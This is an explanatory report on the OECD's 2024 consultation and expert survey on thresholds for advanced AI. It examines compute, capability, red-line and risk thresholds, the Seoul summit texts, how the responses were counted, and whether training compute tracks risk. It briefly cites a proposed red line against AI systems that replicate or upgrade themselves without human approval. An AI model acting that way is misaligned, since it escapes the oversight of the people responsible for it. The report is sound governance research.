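# The OECD's 2024 public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI

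## What did the OECD ask, and why in 2024?

Between 26 July and 1 October 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) held a public consultation on thresholds for advanced artificial intelligence. Anyone could answer six open questions on its website about where governments and companies should set these thresholds and what should happen when a system crosses one. "Advanced AI" here means highly capable models or systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. Other writers call the same systems frontier AI or general-purpose AI.

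The OECD is an organisation of 38 countries that promotes policies to improve people's economic and social well-being. Committees of national delegates review and propose those policies, and a permanent secretariat does the day-to-day work.

The consultation grew out of the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, which the organisation announced in July 2023 to study how AI might develop over the medium and long term and how governments could prepare. Its three co-chairs were Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who directs its Centre for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence; and Michael Schönstein, head of general digital policy at the German Federal Chancellery. In its concept note, the OECD (2023) described the group as part of a network of experts who give informal advice. A working party of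 government delegates is officially responsible for AI policy at the OECD.

The group, which by then had more than 65 members, discussed thresholds at its meeting on 25 June 2024 while choosing topics for its second year. According to the OECD's meeting summary (2024), some members wanted more work on thresholds for advanced AI. One member proposed surveying experts outside the group, with an emphasis on academia and civil society, because governments already consulted the private sector regularly. The consultation opened a month later, and a separate, invitation-only survey of experts followed in September.

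### Four kinds of threshold

The results of both exercises appeared a year later in a white paper. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a point fixed in advance, above which further safeguards become necessary. Members of the Expert Group used speed limits as an example in November 2024. According to the meeting summary (OECD, 2025), they thought a threshold might be appropriate where risk rises substantially above some value, as it does with the speed of a car, but might not be in other settings.

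Most of the later arguments about AI thresholds have a counterpart in speed limits. A town that sets a limit of 50 km/h decides in advance what counts as too fast, so police officers don't have to argue about the danger in each case. The limit is also crude, because a sober driver doing 55 on an empty road may endanger nobody, while a drunk driver doing 45 may kill someone. Speed is an easily measured proxy for what people care about, which is the chance and severity of a crash. The figure of 50 is also partly a matter of choice, since the danger barely changes between 49 and 51.

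For AI, people have proposed drawing the line on several different quantities.

A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. Developers train a model by running it over very large amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers, which takes a countable number of additions and multiplications. These are measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP refers to the total over the whole training run, not the speed of the machines. A machine that performed a million billion operations every second would need about 317 years to reach it.

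A capability threshold concerns what the finished model can do. Schuett and colleagues pair each capability with adequate safeguards, which the developer must have in place once a model has that capability. For example, if a model could give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, the developer might have to ensure that it reliably refuses such requests and protect its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft. Developers check whether a model has reached the threshold by running model evaluations, which are tests of what it can do or tends to do.

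A red line is a capability that is considered unacceptable regardless of safeguards. In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists proposed several red lines, which Schuett and colleagues list. One red line prohibits any system that can replicate or upgrade itself without explicit human approval and help.

A risk threshold, in the strict sense, is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from cybercrime, in which a system may add at most Y percentage points to the chance that criminals use it to do economic damage of a given size, X. If p₀ is the probability of such damage before a developer releases the system and p₁ is the probability afterwards, then p₁ − p₀ must not exceed Y. This is the most direct of the four because it uses no proxy, but it requires somebody to estimate p₀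 and p₁.

Schuett and colleagues warn that neither "capability threshold" nor "red line" has a universally accepted meaning, and that some practitioners define a capability threshold by the ability alone and treat safeguards as the response to crossing it. Usage had also shifted among people working on this project. In June 2024, Koessler and colleagues, including Schuett, described capability thresholds as abilities beyond which a system poses too much risk, without mentioning safeguards. That seems closer to what the 2025 white paper calls a red line.

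The OECD added to the confusion by titling the exercise *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* and using "AI risk thresholds" for thresholds of every kind in four of the six questions. One question concerns "AI risk thresholds based on compute power", which is a contradiction in terms under the stricter definitions. Schuett and colleagues mention the title in their limitations section. They note that some people and organisations use "risk threshold" and "capability threshold" interchangeably, that OpenAI's safety policy is one source of this looser usage, and that the lack of a common understanding may have distorted the results to some degree.

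The problem is probably worse for the consultation than for the expert survey. The survey's organisers gave respondents a set of definitions at the start, while the OECD gave consultation participants only a general one, from the US standards agency NIST. Under that definition, thresholds are values that set decision points and operational limits and trigger a response. Someone who supported "risk thresholds" in a September 2024 comment could have meant any of the four kinds, and only the rest of the comment would show which.

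### The Seoul summit and its two texts

The immediate reason for the consultation was the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. It followed a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 governments had recognised an urgent need to work together to understand and manage the risks of advanced AI. The Seoul summit produced two documents relevant to thresholds, one signed by governments and the other by companies, and the companies committed to much more than the governments did.

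Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, each company agreed to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how it chose them. It would not develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risks below the threshold. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France.

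A day later, in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union acknowledged that they had a role, alongside companies, researchers and civil society, "in identifying thresholds" at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without appropriate safeguards. They planned to work on this together "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. China took part in the Seoul meeting but did not sign the statement.

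In its launch post for the consultation, the OECD wrote that 27 countries and 16 companies had "committed to setting risk thresholds", along with evaluation criteria and approaches to mitigation. This is accurate for the companies but considerably overstates the governments' text. The governments stated an ambition to develop proposals, which is much weaker than a commitment to set thresholds. Identifying the point where risks become severe also leaves open what anyone has to do on reaching it.

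On the day of the statement, the UK Government, which had co-chaired the summit, also said in its press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that the countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. In the same release, Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said that countries would collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe. By February 2025 the OECD was using more exact wording. Its programme for a side event at the French summit, *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), refers to an ambition to identify thresholds.

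The 27 governments had decided very little under the text they signed, and respondents could still argue that thresholds were the wrong tool. Had the governments already bound themselves to set thresholds, the OECD would have been asking the public for help with the details. The ministers' plan also largely explains the timing. They wanted proposals ready for a summit in February 2025, so anyone hoping to inform those proposals had to collect views in the second half of 2024.

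### The thresholds of mid-2024

Neither Seoul text mentions computing power. The companies listed capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards and the context of deployment as possible bases for a threshold, and allowed for other risk factors. The ministers' list is similar but also includes a system's reach.

Governments that had already put thresholds into legal instruments had based them on training compute instead. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the US government has since rescinded, placed requirements on companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A draft bill in California had similar aims. The executive order's threshold was ten times the AI Act's, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have exceeded only the AI Act's.

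Companies mostly based their thresholds on capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies that tied certain actions to levels of risk, which they judged by what their models could do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the usual mechanism in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of such documents. Developers commit to testing whether a model is approaching an ability that could enable severe or catastrophic harm. If it is, they strengthen the security around the model's weights and add protections against misuse. They also state the conditions under which they would halt development or deployment because those measures are not enough.

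The OECD also cited a weaker precedent, an earlier set of voluntary commitments that the US government had proposed and 15 leading companies had accepted. The companies had pledged to report publicly on what their systems could do and to discuss the risks to society. The OECD said only that such reporting could be relevant to setting thresholds.

By the summer of 2024, there were two approaches. Legislators and officials counted the operations used to train a model, which an outsider can check without access to the model. Developers tested models' abilities, which are more closely tied to the danger, but they largely did the testing themselves. Researchers had begun to debate both approaches. Koessler and colleagues published their case for risk thresholds in June. In July, the month the consultation opened, Cohere, an AI developer that had signed the Seoul commitments, published a policy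 primer called *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). The primer focused on the growing evidence that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. Cohere had an interest in the outcome, as any developer would, but the OECD was hearing the same objection elsewhere.

### The doubts in the launch post

The OECD broadly favoured thresholds when it launched the consultation. It wrote that determining which systems pose a significant risk is difficult and that thresholds can help. It also cited the Expert Group's earlier work, which had identified the controlled development and deployment of high-risk systems as one of the most important actions for governments.

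Even so, the post contains some fairly serious reservations, most of which the OECD attributed to unnamed critics. Some argued that thresholds set at a specific level of computing power were "somewhat arbitrary" and could have unintended consequences. In the summary of the June meeting, outside experts make the same complaint without the word "somewhat". The OECD also observed that the wording of some policy documents suggests compute is a temporary proxy, to be used until someone can identify and measure thresholds based more directly on capability.

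The OECD was blunter about companies' voluntary commitments, such as those made in Seoul. It called them useful but wrote that "they are not enforceable", and said some people believed they might not be enough to prevent a very negative impact on people, society and the planet. Together, the OECD's reservations applied to nearly everything in place at the time, because the figures with legal force might be arbitrary and the commitments that covered capabilities were not legally binding.

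### The six questions

The same six questions appeared in the launch post and on a separate page, the OECD's *Public consultation on AI risk thresholds* (2024), where participants typed in their answers and could discuss one another's. All were open-ended. In paraphrase, with what each was after:

1. *Which publications or other resources on AI risk thresholds have you found useful?* The research literature was young and scattered, and this was a way of collecting it from the people who read it.
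2. *How far are thresholds based on computing power appropriate for mitigating the risks of advanced AI?* The OECD was asking for a verdict on the kind of threshold that the EU and the United States had just adopted, and that critics were calling arbitrary.
3. *How far would other types of threshold be valuable, and which types?* This was an invitation to name alternatives. Capability thresholds, red lines and thresholds on harm all belong here, along with anything else a participant could think of.
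4. *How can governments or companies identify specific thresholds and measure real systems against them?* There are two jobs in this question. One is choosing where the line goes, which is partly a judgement about how much risk people should accept. The other is testing whether a given system is over it, which is a problem of measurement.
5. *What requirements should apply to systems that exceed a threshold?* A line with no consequence attached does nothing, and the instruments of the day varied widely here, from a duty to report to a promise not to release the model.
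6. *What else should the OECD and its partners keep in mind when designing or implementing thresholds?* This was the place for warnings and for whatever the other questions had missed.

The consultation asked one question about compute thresholds and grouped every other basis for a threshold into another question, under the label "other types". That was reasonable in July 2024, when the legal instruments used compute. But the list prompted everyone who worked through it to discuss compute and no one to discuss red lines, so a participant who left out red lines may have been indifferent to them or may not have thought of them. Schuett and colleagues count how many participants raised a given point, and because of this difference in prompting, a direct comparison between their counts for compute and for everything else would be misleading.

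The list also lacks a plain question about whether thresholds are a good idea. A sceptic could answer "not at all" to the questions about compute and about other types, and could use the last question to object to the whole approach. But the questions about method and consequences are worded as if somebody will set thresholds, and the post containing them was encouraging. When the Expert Group discussed the preliminary results in November 2024, participants asked for more thought about whether and when thresholds are the right tool for governing AI.

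### Dates and partners

The consultation opened on 26 July 2024, and the OECD first asked for comments by 10 September. Digital Policy Alert (2024), a tracker of digital regulation, recorded both dates. The OECD later extended the deadline by three weeks to 1 October, which brought the total to a little over nine weeks. It changed the headline of its launch post to match, but gave no reason there. The page with the questions kept the September deadline. The abstract of the 2025 white paper gives August to October 2024 as the period for the consultation and the expert survey together, although its methods section has the exact dates.

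The OECD secretariat issued the launch post on behalf of the three co-chairs, with a disclaimer that the opinions in it did not necessarily reflect the official views of the organisation or its member countries. The post described joining forces with "a diverse array of stakeholders" but showed these partners only as a block of logos. The white paper helps identify them, since its authors come from the OECD's AI policy unit, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Oxford and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Schuett and colleagues also mention that two partners drafted policy papers, one on compute thresholds and one on risk thresholds. The risk thresholds paper is by Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, so some of the people behind the consultation had published their own views on its subject a few weeks before it opened.

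## Who answered, and how were the answers counted?

Anyone with an internet connection could answer the OECD's six questions, but Schuett and colleagues report only 45 participants over the nine weeks. Participants posted free-text comments below the questions after signing in with a Google, Microsoft or Apple account or registering with Disqus, a service that runs comment sections on other organisations' websites. One person emailed an anonymous response instead. The OECD advertised the consultation through its launch post, by email and on LinkedIn, so it probably reached mostly people who already followed its work on AI.

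The turnout of 45 people was low by the OECD's own standard. In describing the Expert Group's plans, the OECD wrote that it would hold public consultations "to ensure all voices are heard", because the future of AI will affect everyone. So few people can't represent everyone, or even everyone who works on AI policy. Their arguments can still be good, since an argument's strength doesn't depend on how many people make it. The consultation is therefore much more useful as a collection of arguments than as a measure of opinion.

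The comments weren't independent of one another either. The OECD set the exercise up as a public discussion, and participants could read earlier comments before writing their own. They might have repeated a point that persuaded them, or left one out because someone else had already made it. It's unclear which happened more often, so the counts for popular points may be too high or too low.

### Who the participants were

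Schuett and colleagues list the participants' names in an appendix, but not their employers or countries. Other documents give the affiliations of about a quarter of them.

Four participants in the expert survey also gave their names and affiliations: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and the AI research institute Mila, Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND, Tom David of PRISM, and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety centre. Francesca Rossi, one of the Expert Group's co-chairs, also took part.

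Several other participants had a professional interest in the subject. Sara Hooker had just published a critique of compute thresholds. Tereza Zoumpalova later co-wrote a report on AI red lines for The Future Society. Eva Behrens worked on thresholds at the International Center for Future Generations. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) compares the management of AI risk with practice in nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. Melissa Hopkins is probably the Melissa Hopkins who co-wrote *NIST AI 800-1 2PD, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Hanke, Hopkins and colleagues, 2025), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's response to a different consultation.

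The participants who can be traced look more like a second, smaller panel of specialists, although Schuett and colleagues describe the consultation as an opportunity for the general public. Some of the others may well be ordinary members of the public, but their names alone don't show this. One participant signed as "Herp Derpingson", evidently a pseudonym, and two gave only a first name. The sign-in showed that a commenter had an account somewhere but didn't confirm their identity.

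Governments and the largest AI developers, which would have to apply any threshold, seem to be nearly absent. No government body appears on the list, and none of the participants with a traceable employer worked for a government or for a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Some of the remaining thirty or so may have. The consultation therefore shows little about what either group thought of thresholds in 2024.

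The list also doesn't match the headline figure. It has 47 entries (45 names plus "Anon1" and "Anon2"), while the methods section gives 45 participants and only one anonymous email. Leaving out both anonymous entries gives 45, but Schuett and colleagues include the anonymous emailer in their total. Counting two people who signed a joint letter as one participant only reduces the total to 46. The discrepancy is too small to affect any finding.

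### Two organisations with their own records

That joint letter came from ACT | The App Association, a trade association for small technology businesses. *Comments of ACT* expresses general support for responsible and "pro-innovation" governance of advanced AI. It urges the OECD to align its work with two documents the association had already published, one setting out AI policy principles and the other defining the roles of developers, distributors, deployers and users of AI in healthcare. The letter takes no position on compute thresholds or any other specific kind of threshold, yet its two signatories, Scarpelli and Sankararaman, each have an entry on the list of participants. If the analysts worked from that list, they could have counted any point they found in the letter twice.

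The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which advises governments and international bodies on AI, is the only organisation on the list under its own name. CAIDP's register of public statements dates its OECD comments to 1 October 2024, the day the consultation closed. Responding to consultations is a large part of its work, and the same register includes statements to the US Congress, the G7 and the UK's data protection regulator, as well as a 2021 statement to the OECD on how to classify AI systems. CAIDP's Merve Hickok is also among the named respondents to the expert survey.

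### From comments to counts

Two policy analysts turned the comments into numbers. They first read the comments and drafted a coding manual, a list of topics with labels for the points people make about each. The topics followed the OECD's questions fairly closely, with an extra one on how compute thresholds relate to other types of threshold.

Each analyst then labelled the comments independently. They could attach as many labels as applied on most topics, but had to choose one on whether compute and other thresholds complement each other. They then met, merged labels that meant much the same thing, and wrote a final list with descriptions. They used that list to check how far they agreed and settled the remaining differences. Schuett and colleagues report a mention count (N) for each label, which is the number of participants who made that point.

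Suppose a participant wrote that training compute is easy to count, that any fixed figure will soon be out of date, and that regulators should therefore combine compute thresholds with tests of capability. This answer would add one to the count for "quantifiable" (an advantage), one for "quickly outdated" (a drawback), and one for using compute alongside other thresholds. The counts for the advantages of compute thresholds alone add up to 47, more than the number of participants. Subtracting mentions of drawbacks from mentions of advantages would therefore not give a balance of opinion.

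The single-choice topic is an exception because its counts can't overlap. They cover 33 people, and the other twelve presumably didn't address the question or wrote nothing about it that the analysts could classify.

For most topics, Schuett and colleagues don't report how many people answered. For example, ten participants suggested scenario planning as a way to set thresholds, but readers can't tell whether that was close to a consensus among, say, twelve respondents or a minority idea among forty.

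Merging labels also loses some detail. Fourteen participants were counted under the point that compute thresholds can quickly become outdated. Schuett and colleagues attribute this to improvements in training methods, inconsistent figures across different bills, and Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. A legislator could fix the inconsistency by copying another country's number, but that wouldn't address the other two problems. The count of 14 doesn't show how many participants raised each one.

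Another limitation is that the counts don't show whether participants who left out an idea disagreed with it. Only three participants mentioned self-replication as a red line. But when the organisers of the expert survey asked directly whether some thresholds should be red lines, the average answer was "somewhat agree" (M = 1.01). The consultation had no question about red lines, which probably explains most of the difference. A high count is some evidence that an idea was widespread among the people who wrote in, but a low count is hardly evidence that few of them held it.

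There is no published figure for how often the two analysts agreed before they settled their differences. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that some subjectivity may remain. Such subjectivity matters little for a label such as "quantifiable" but more for "accountability and liability requirements", where an analyst has to decide whether a passing remark about reporting counts.

Separately, three analysts pooled the written comments from the consultation and the expert survey. They kept a comment under a theme only if at least two of them considered it relevant, then grouped these comments and chose quotations to illustrate each group. Schuett and colleagues draw on this pool when they discuss the results. It is sometimes hard to tell whether "some participants" means members of the public or invited experts.

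### The expert survey

The survey ran from mid-September to mid-October 2024, and the organisers extended its deadline three times. They invited 379 people. Of these, 268 belonged to the OECD's wider network of AI experts, which includes the Expert Group. The other 111 were AI researchers outside the network, at institutions including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The median researcher in this second group had 2,250 citations.

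166 people took part, or 43.8% of those invited. The OECD attributes all 166 to its own network in its summary of the November 2024 meeting. The white paper's later account is more detailed and seems more reliable, although it doesn't break down the 166 by where they came from.

Respondents rated 98 statements, arranged under 13 questions, from −2 for "strongly disagree" to +2 for "strongly agree". They could also answer "I don't know", skip any statement, and explain their answers in writing. A statement's average rating is its mean agreement, written M. Everyone counted in that average considered the same statement, so a low M indicates low agreement, whereas a low mention count may only mean that few people thought to raise the point.

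More than 40 of the 98 statements averaged above +1, while only five averaged −0.42 or lower. Some of this is surely real agreement, as few people would object to the idea that thresholds should be justified, for example. But respondents to surveys like this also tend to agree with what they read. A score of +1 is therefore fairly ordinary here, and it is safer to compare statements with one another than to read much into a single positive average.

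Many respondents dropped out before the end. Around 160 people rated each statement under the first question, on the qualities thresholds should have, but only 112 to 114 did so for the last question, on how thresholds should change as AI improves. The results on what companies should do after crossing a threshold come from late in the questionnaire, so they cover only the respondents who had continued that far.

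The questions about sector and country came at the very end:

| Sector | Share | Country | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 25.9% | United States | 31.0% |
| Public sector | 24.1% | United Kingdom | 16.4% |
| Private sector | 21.6% | France | 13.8% |
| Civil society | 20.7% | Canada | 5.2% |
| Other | 7.7% | Other countries | 33.6% |

These respondents were spread fairly evenly across sectors, but about 61% came from three countries. Men made up 64.7% and women 26.7%, and the rest preferred not to say.

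The respondents who agreed to be named include four Microsoft employees, who share one entry, and one person each from Google and IBM. They also include officials from several ministries and a member of the UK House of Lords. No named respondent gives OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind as an affiliation, but about two thirds of all respondents stayed anonymous.

Schuett and colleagues write that three people are known to have taken part in both the consultation and the expert survey, but their own lists share four names: Bengio, Heim, David and Segerie. They may have missed Segerie because he shares an entry with a colleague on the survey list. The true overlap could be larger because many survey respondents are anonymous. Agreement between the commenters and the experts therefore comes partly from people who belong to both groups.

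Other figures reported for the survey don't add up either. The diagram of the sample shows 116 people who completed the survey and 55 who did not, which makes 171 rather than 166. The percentages in the table all fit a base of 116, so the 55 should probably be 50. Schuett and colleagues also write that 54 respondents agreed to be named and 111 did not, a total of 165. The list of names has 55 entries, which would bring the total to 166.

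A more troublesome mistake is in the large chart of answers to every statement, where three headings seem to be in the wrong places. Statements about pausing development and notifying governments appear under "Who should verify whether AI systems exceed any thresholds?", statements about auditors appear under the heading on mitigations, and statements about mitigations appear under the heading on what actions companies should take. Anyone who relied on the chart's headings would misreport questions 10 to 12. The main text and the full questionnaire at the back have the correct pairings.

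### What the survey could not find out

The survey's most serious limitation is that its organisers never asked respondents whether thresholds are a suitable tool for governing advanced AI, or which problems they suit. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable. A respondent who thought thresholds were a mistake could still agree that any thresholds should be enforceable and open to outside verification. Strong agreement with these statements is therefore evidence about what a good threshold would look like, but it isn't evidence that governments should adopt one.

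Four respondents thought the consultation's design was unsuitable for capturing diverse views, because the fixed answers left little room for anyone who rejected the assumptions or the terminology. A few thought the organisers had assumed that risk rises directly with capability. Others objected to the focus on individual models, which tended to exclude risks from larger systems or from many AI systems interacting.

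Schuett and colleagues reply that the written answers and the public consultation at least partly meet these objections. This is fair up to a point, as some participants did question whether thresholds are appropriate at all. But neither exercise can be used to estimate how common that doubt was, because a count of mentions depends heavily on what people happened to bring up. Four complaints out of 166 is also weak evidence of how many people disliked the format, since those who did had good reason to close the page.

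The wording of some statements also caused difficulties. The organisers defined a "future-proof" threshold as one that is updated periodically, but many readers would take it to mean one that doesn't need updating. Some statements combined a claim with a reason for it. For example, respondents had to rate the statement that, because current methods of estimating risk are unreliable, exceeding a risk threshold should not automatically block a system's release. Respondents who opposed automatic rules for a different reason had no good answer, and neither did those who considered the methods unreliable but still wanted a strict rule.

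The comparisons between the private sector and everyone else need particular caution. Schuett and colleagues warn that the two groups were unbalanced but don't state how many people each comparison included. All five averages they print for the private sector match a whole number of twelfths, and all five for the other respondents match a whole number of thirty-thirds, so the comparisons may rest on as few as 12 people from the private sector and 33 from elsewhere. In groups that small, two or three unusual respondents could noticeably shift an average.

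Outsiders can't check most of this. To protect respondents' anonymity, Schuett and colleagues decided not to release the survey's written answers or demographic data. That was a reasonable promise to people who might be criticising their own employers or governments, but readers have to take the analysis of the written answers largely on trust.

### What the participants had been reading

Participants recommended 79 resources in response to the consultation's opening question, which was about useful publications. The breakdown lists 37 academic papers, 14 blog posts or websites, 13 government documents, 12 industry reports and 2 others, which adds up to 78, not 79.

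Eleven participants cited *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* by Koessler and colleagues, eight cited Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), and seven cited Hooker's *On the limitations of compute thresholds as a governance strategy*. The EU's AI Act and NIST's risk management framework came next, with five mentions each. All three papers had appeared between May and July 2024, only weeks or months before participants cited them.

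The literature was also very small, and written by people close to the project. Hooker and Heim both commented in the consultation. Heim also answered the expert survey, as did Markus Anderljung, one of Koessler's co-authors. The remaining co-author, Jonas Schuett, is the lead author of the white paper that reports the count. None of this is improper, since an open call on a specialised subject naturally attracts specialists. The published figures don't show whether any of them recommended their own work. But with totals of 11, 8 and 7, a few recommendations from authors and their colleagues could change the order, so the ranking is better evidence of which papers this circle knew than of which are best.

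Hooker criticises the lack of evidence behind existing compute thresholds, while Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a first filter for finding models that need closer examination.

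## How well does training compute track risk?

Hooker, Heim and Koessler disagree about what compute thresholds can achieve, but they all start from the same quantity, and it is fairly easy to work out. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It also has parameters, which is another name for its weights. For every token the model reads, the computer carries out about six operations per parameter: two to predict the next token, and four to work out how to change the parameter so that later predictions improve. This gives a widely used approximation:

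training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At the standard estimate of six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, lists the same figure. The model was therefore over the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but under the American one of 10^26.

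Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler use the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Over a week it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20. Reaching 10^25 FLOP at that rate takes about 53,000 chip-weeks, or 5,300 chips running for ten weeks. Chips don't run at full speed throughout training, so a developer would need more chips or more time.

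Training compute is simple to calculate once someone has decided which parts of training to include. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text (pre-training), then improve it in later stages, for example by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside one small robotics model. Other companies may also fine-tune the same model many times, and measuring every version again would be a lot of work for little gain. A recital in the EU's AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in the total as well.

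Counting only pre-training compute was reasonable in 2024 but looks much less so now. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of a proxy becoming unreliable. One reason is the growing importance of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards its successes.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, found other gaps in the policies she examined. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their network for each token, and the policies didn't specify whether to count the whole network or just the active part. She thought regulators should count all of it, since the model's performance depends on every part. The policies also gave no guidance on products that pass a task through several models in turn.

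### From compute to loss, capability and risk

Nobody worries about arithmetic for its own sake. The case for counting it rests on scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers have found by training many models of different sizes and comparing them. They relate a model's training compute to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. The usual form is a power law:

loss ≈ E + a × C^(−b)

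Here C is the training compute, E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and researchers fit a and b to the data. If b were 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute would multiply the removable part of the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. Another tenfold increase would take 11% off what was left. Each improvement requires far more compute than the last, but the pattern is regular enough for developers to predict the loss of a model trained with a lot of compute from a series of models trained with much less.

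Heim and Koessler argue that more training compute tends to lower a model's loss, that a lower loss tends to make the model more capable, and that greater capability tends to bring greater risk, both because people can misuse the model for worse things and because more people will rely on it. They accept that each of these relationships is imperfect.

The link from compute to loss is the strongest, although it is an observed pattern and may not continue. Hooker points out that researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models, because each data point requires a training run, and that they have had trouble replicating some results under slightly different assumptions. A new architecture could also change the relationship, as convolutional networks did for image recognition after 2012. The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed were lukewarm about using scaling laws to set compute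 thresholds (M = 0.31).

A model's loss, or prediction error, is an imperfect guide to what it can do. Hooker cites evidence that code generation improves predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities improve erratically. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, though on several of these they recovered with further scaling. Apparent jumps can also come from how a test is scored. Suppose a maths problem takes ten steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will solve the whole problem about 11% of the time, but if its accuracy per step rises to 95%, it will solve the problem about 60% of the time. A regulator who checked only the final answers would see a leap, even though the underlying skill had improved fairly gradually.

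How much risk a model's capabilities create depends on many things besides the model. Heim and Koessler mention how many people want to misuse AI and how able they are, whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and how well society copes with attacks and failures. A FLOP count includes none of these, and it also leaves out safety training. Hooker compares two models with the same training compute, only one of which has had safety training. A compute threshold treats them identically, although the safety-trained model is much less dangerous.

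If the correlation at each of the three links between compute and risk were 0.8 (an invented figure) and the errors were independent, the overall correlation would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. This helps explain how Heim and Koessler can rely on each link and still call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

### The case for counting compute

Participants in the consultation gave several reasons to use this crude proxy anyway. Schuett and colleagues counted 19 who argued that, because compute is a proxy for capability, regulators can use it to assess systems before development and deployment. Timing is probably its clearest advantage. Developers plan the largest training runs carefully, because these need tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars, so they know roughly how much compute they will use. Nobody can test the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, and forecasts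 of those abilities are unreliable. A regulator that wants developers to protect model weights from theft during training has to decide which models need this before there is anything to test.

Twelve participants mentioned that training compute is quantifiable, and six that thresholds based on it are enforceable. Three participants called these thresholds simple, three externally verifiable, three objective, and one equitable. Most of these properties make a rule convenient, but a measure unrelated to risk could also be quantifiable, simple and objective. Convenience therefore helps only if compute tracks risk at least roughly.

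External verification can be difficult. Heim and Koessler have cloud companies in mind, which can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model or its data. Outsiders without that access often have to guess. When Epoch AI listed 33 models that it thought had reached 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, it rated only nine of its estimates as high-precision, and it couldn't confidently rule out that another 22 models had reached that level. For some of the 33, it estimated compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tried it on models with known compute. A regulator who had to do the same would be using capability to estimate compute, although a compute threshold is meant to use compute as a proxy for capability.

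Heim and Koessler add that because compute tracks cost, a compute threshold spares small firms. They estimate that renting the chips for a final training run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024, and a run of 10^26 about $70 million. A university department could hardly reach either threshold, and a company that spends $70 million on chips can presumably afford the administrative work of complying. One consultation participant made much the same argument.

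This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that, for chips used in machine learning, the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $7 million run would cost about $1.9 million four years later.

By late 2026, the cost of a low threshold had become a political issue in the United States. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) describes a draft bill, attributed to Anthropic, that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that it would eventually cover much smaller start-ups. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. His objection follows from the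 claim that compute tracks cost, because many more companies will be able to afford a fixed number of operations a few years after 2023, when only rich companies could.

### Hooker's critique and the reply

More participants objected that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk (N = 25) than cited any single advantage of compute thresholds. Some of the objectors may well have supported the thresholds, however, so the counts don't divide participants into opponents and supporters. Schuett and colleagues illustrate the objection with a comment that calls compute "only a crude proxy for model capabilities and an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm. The same sentence appears word for word in the summary of Heim and Koessler's paper, which defends compute thresholds.

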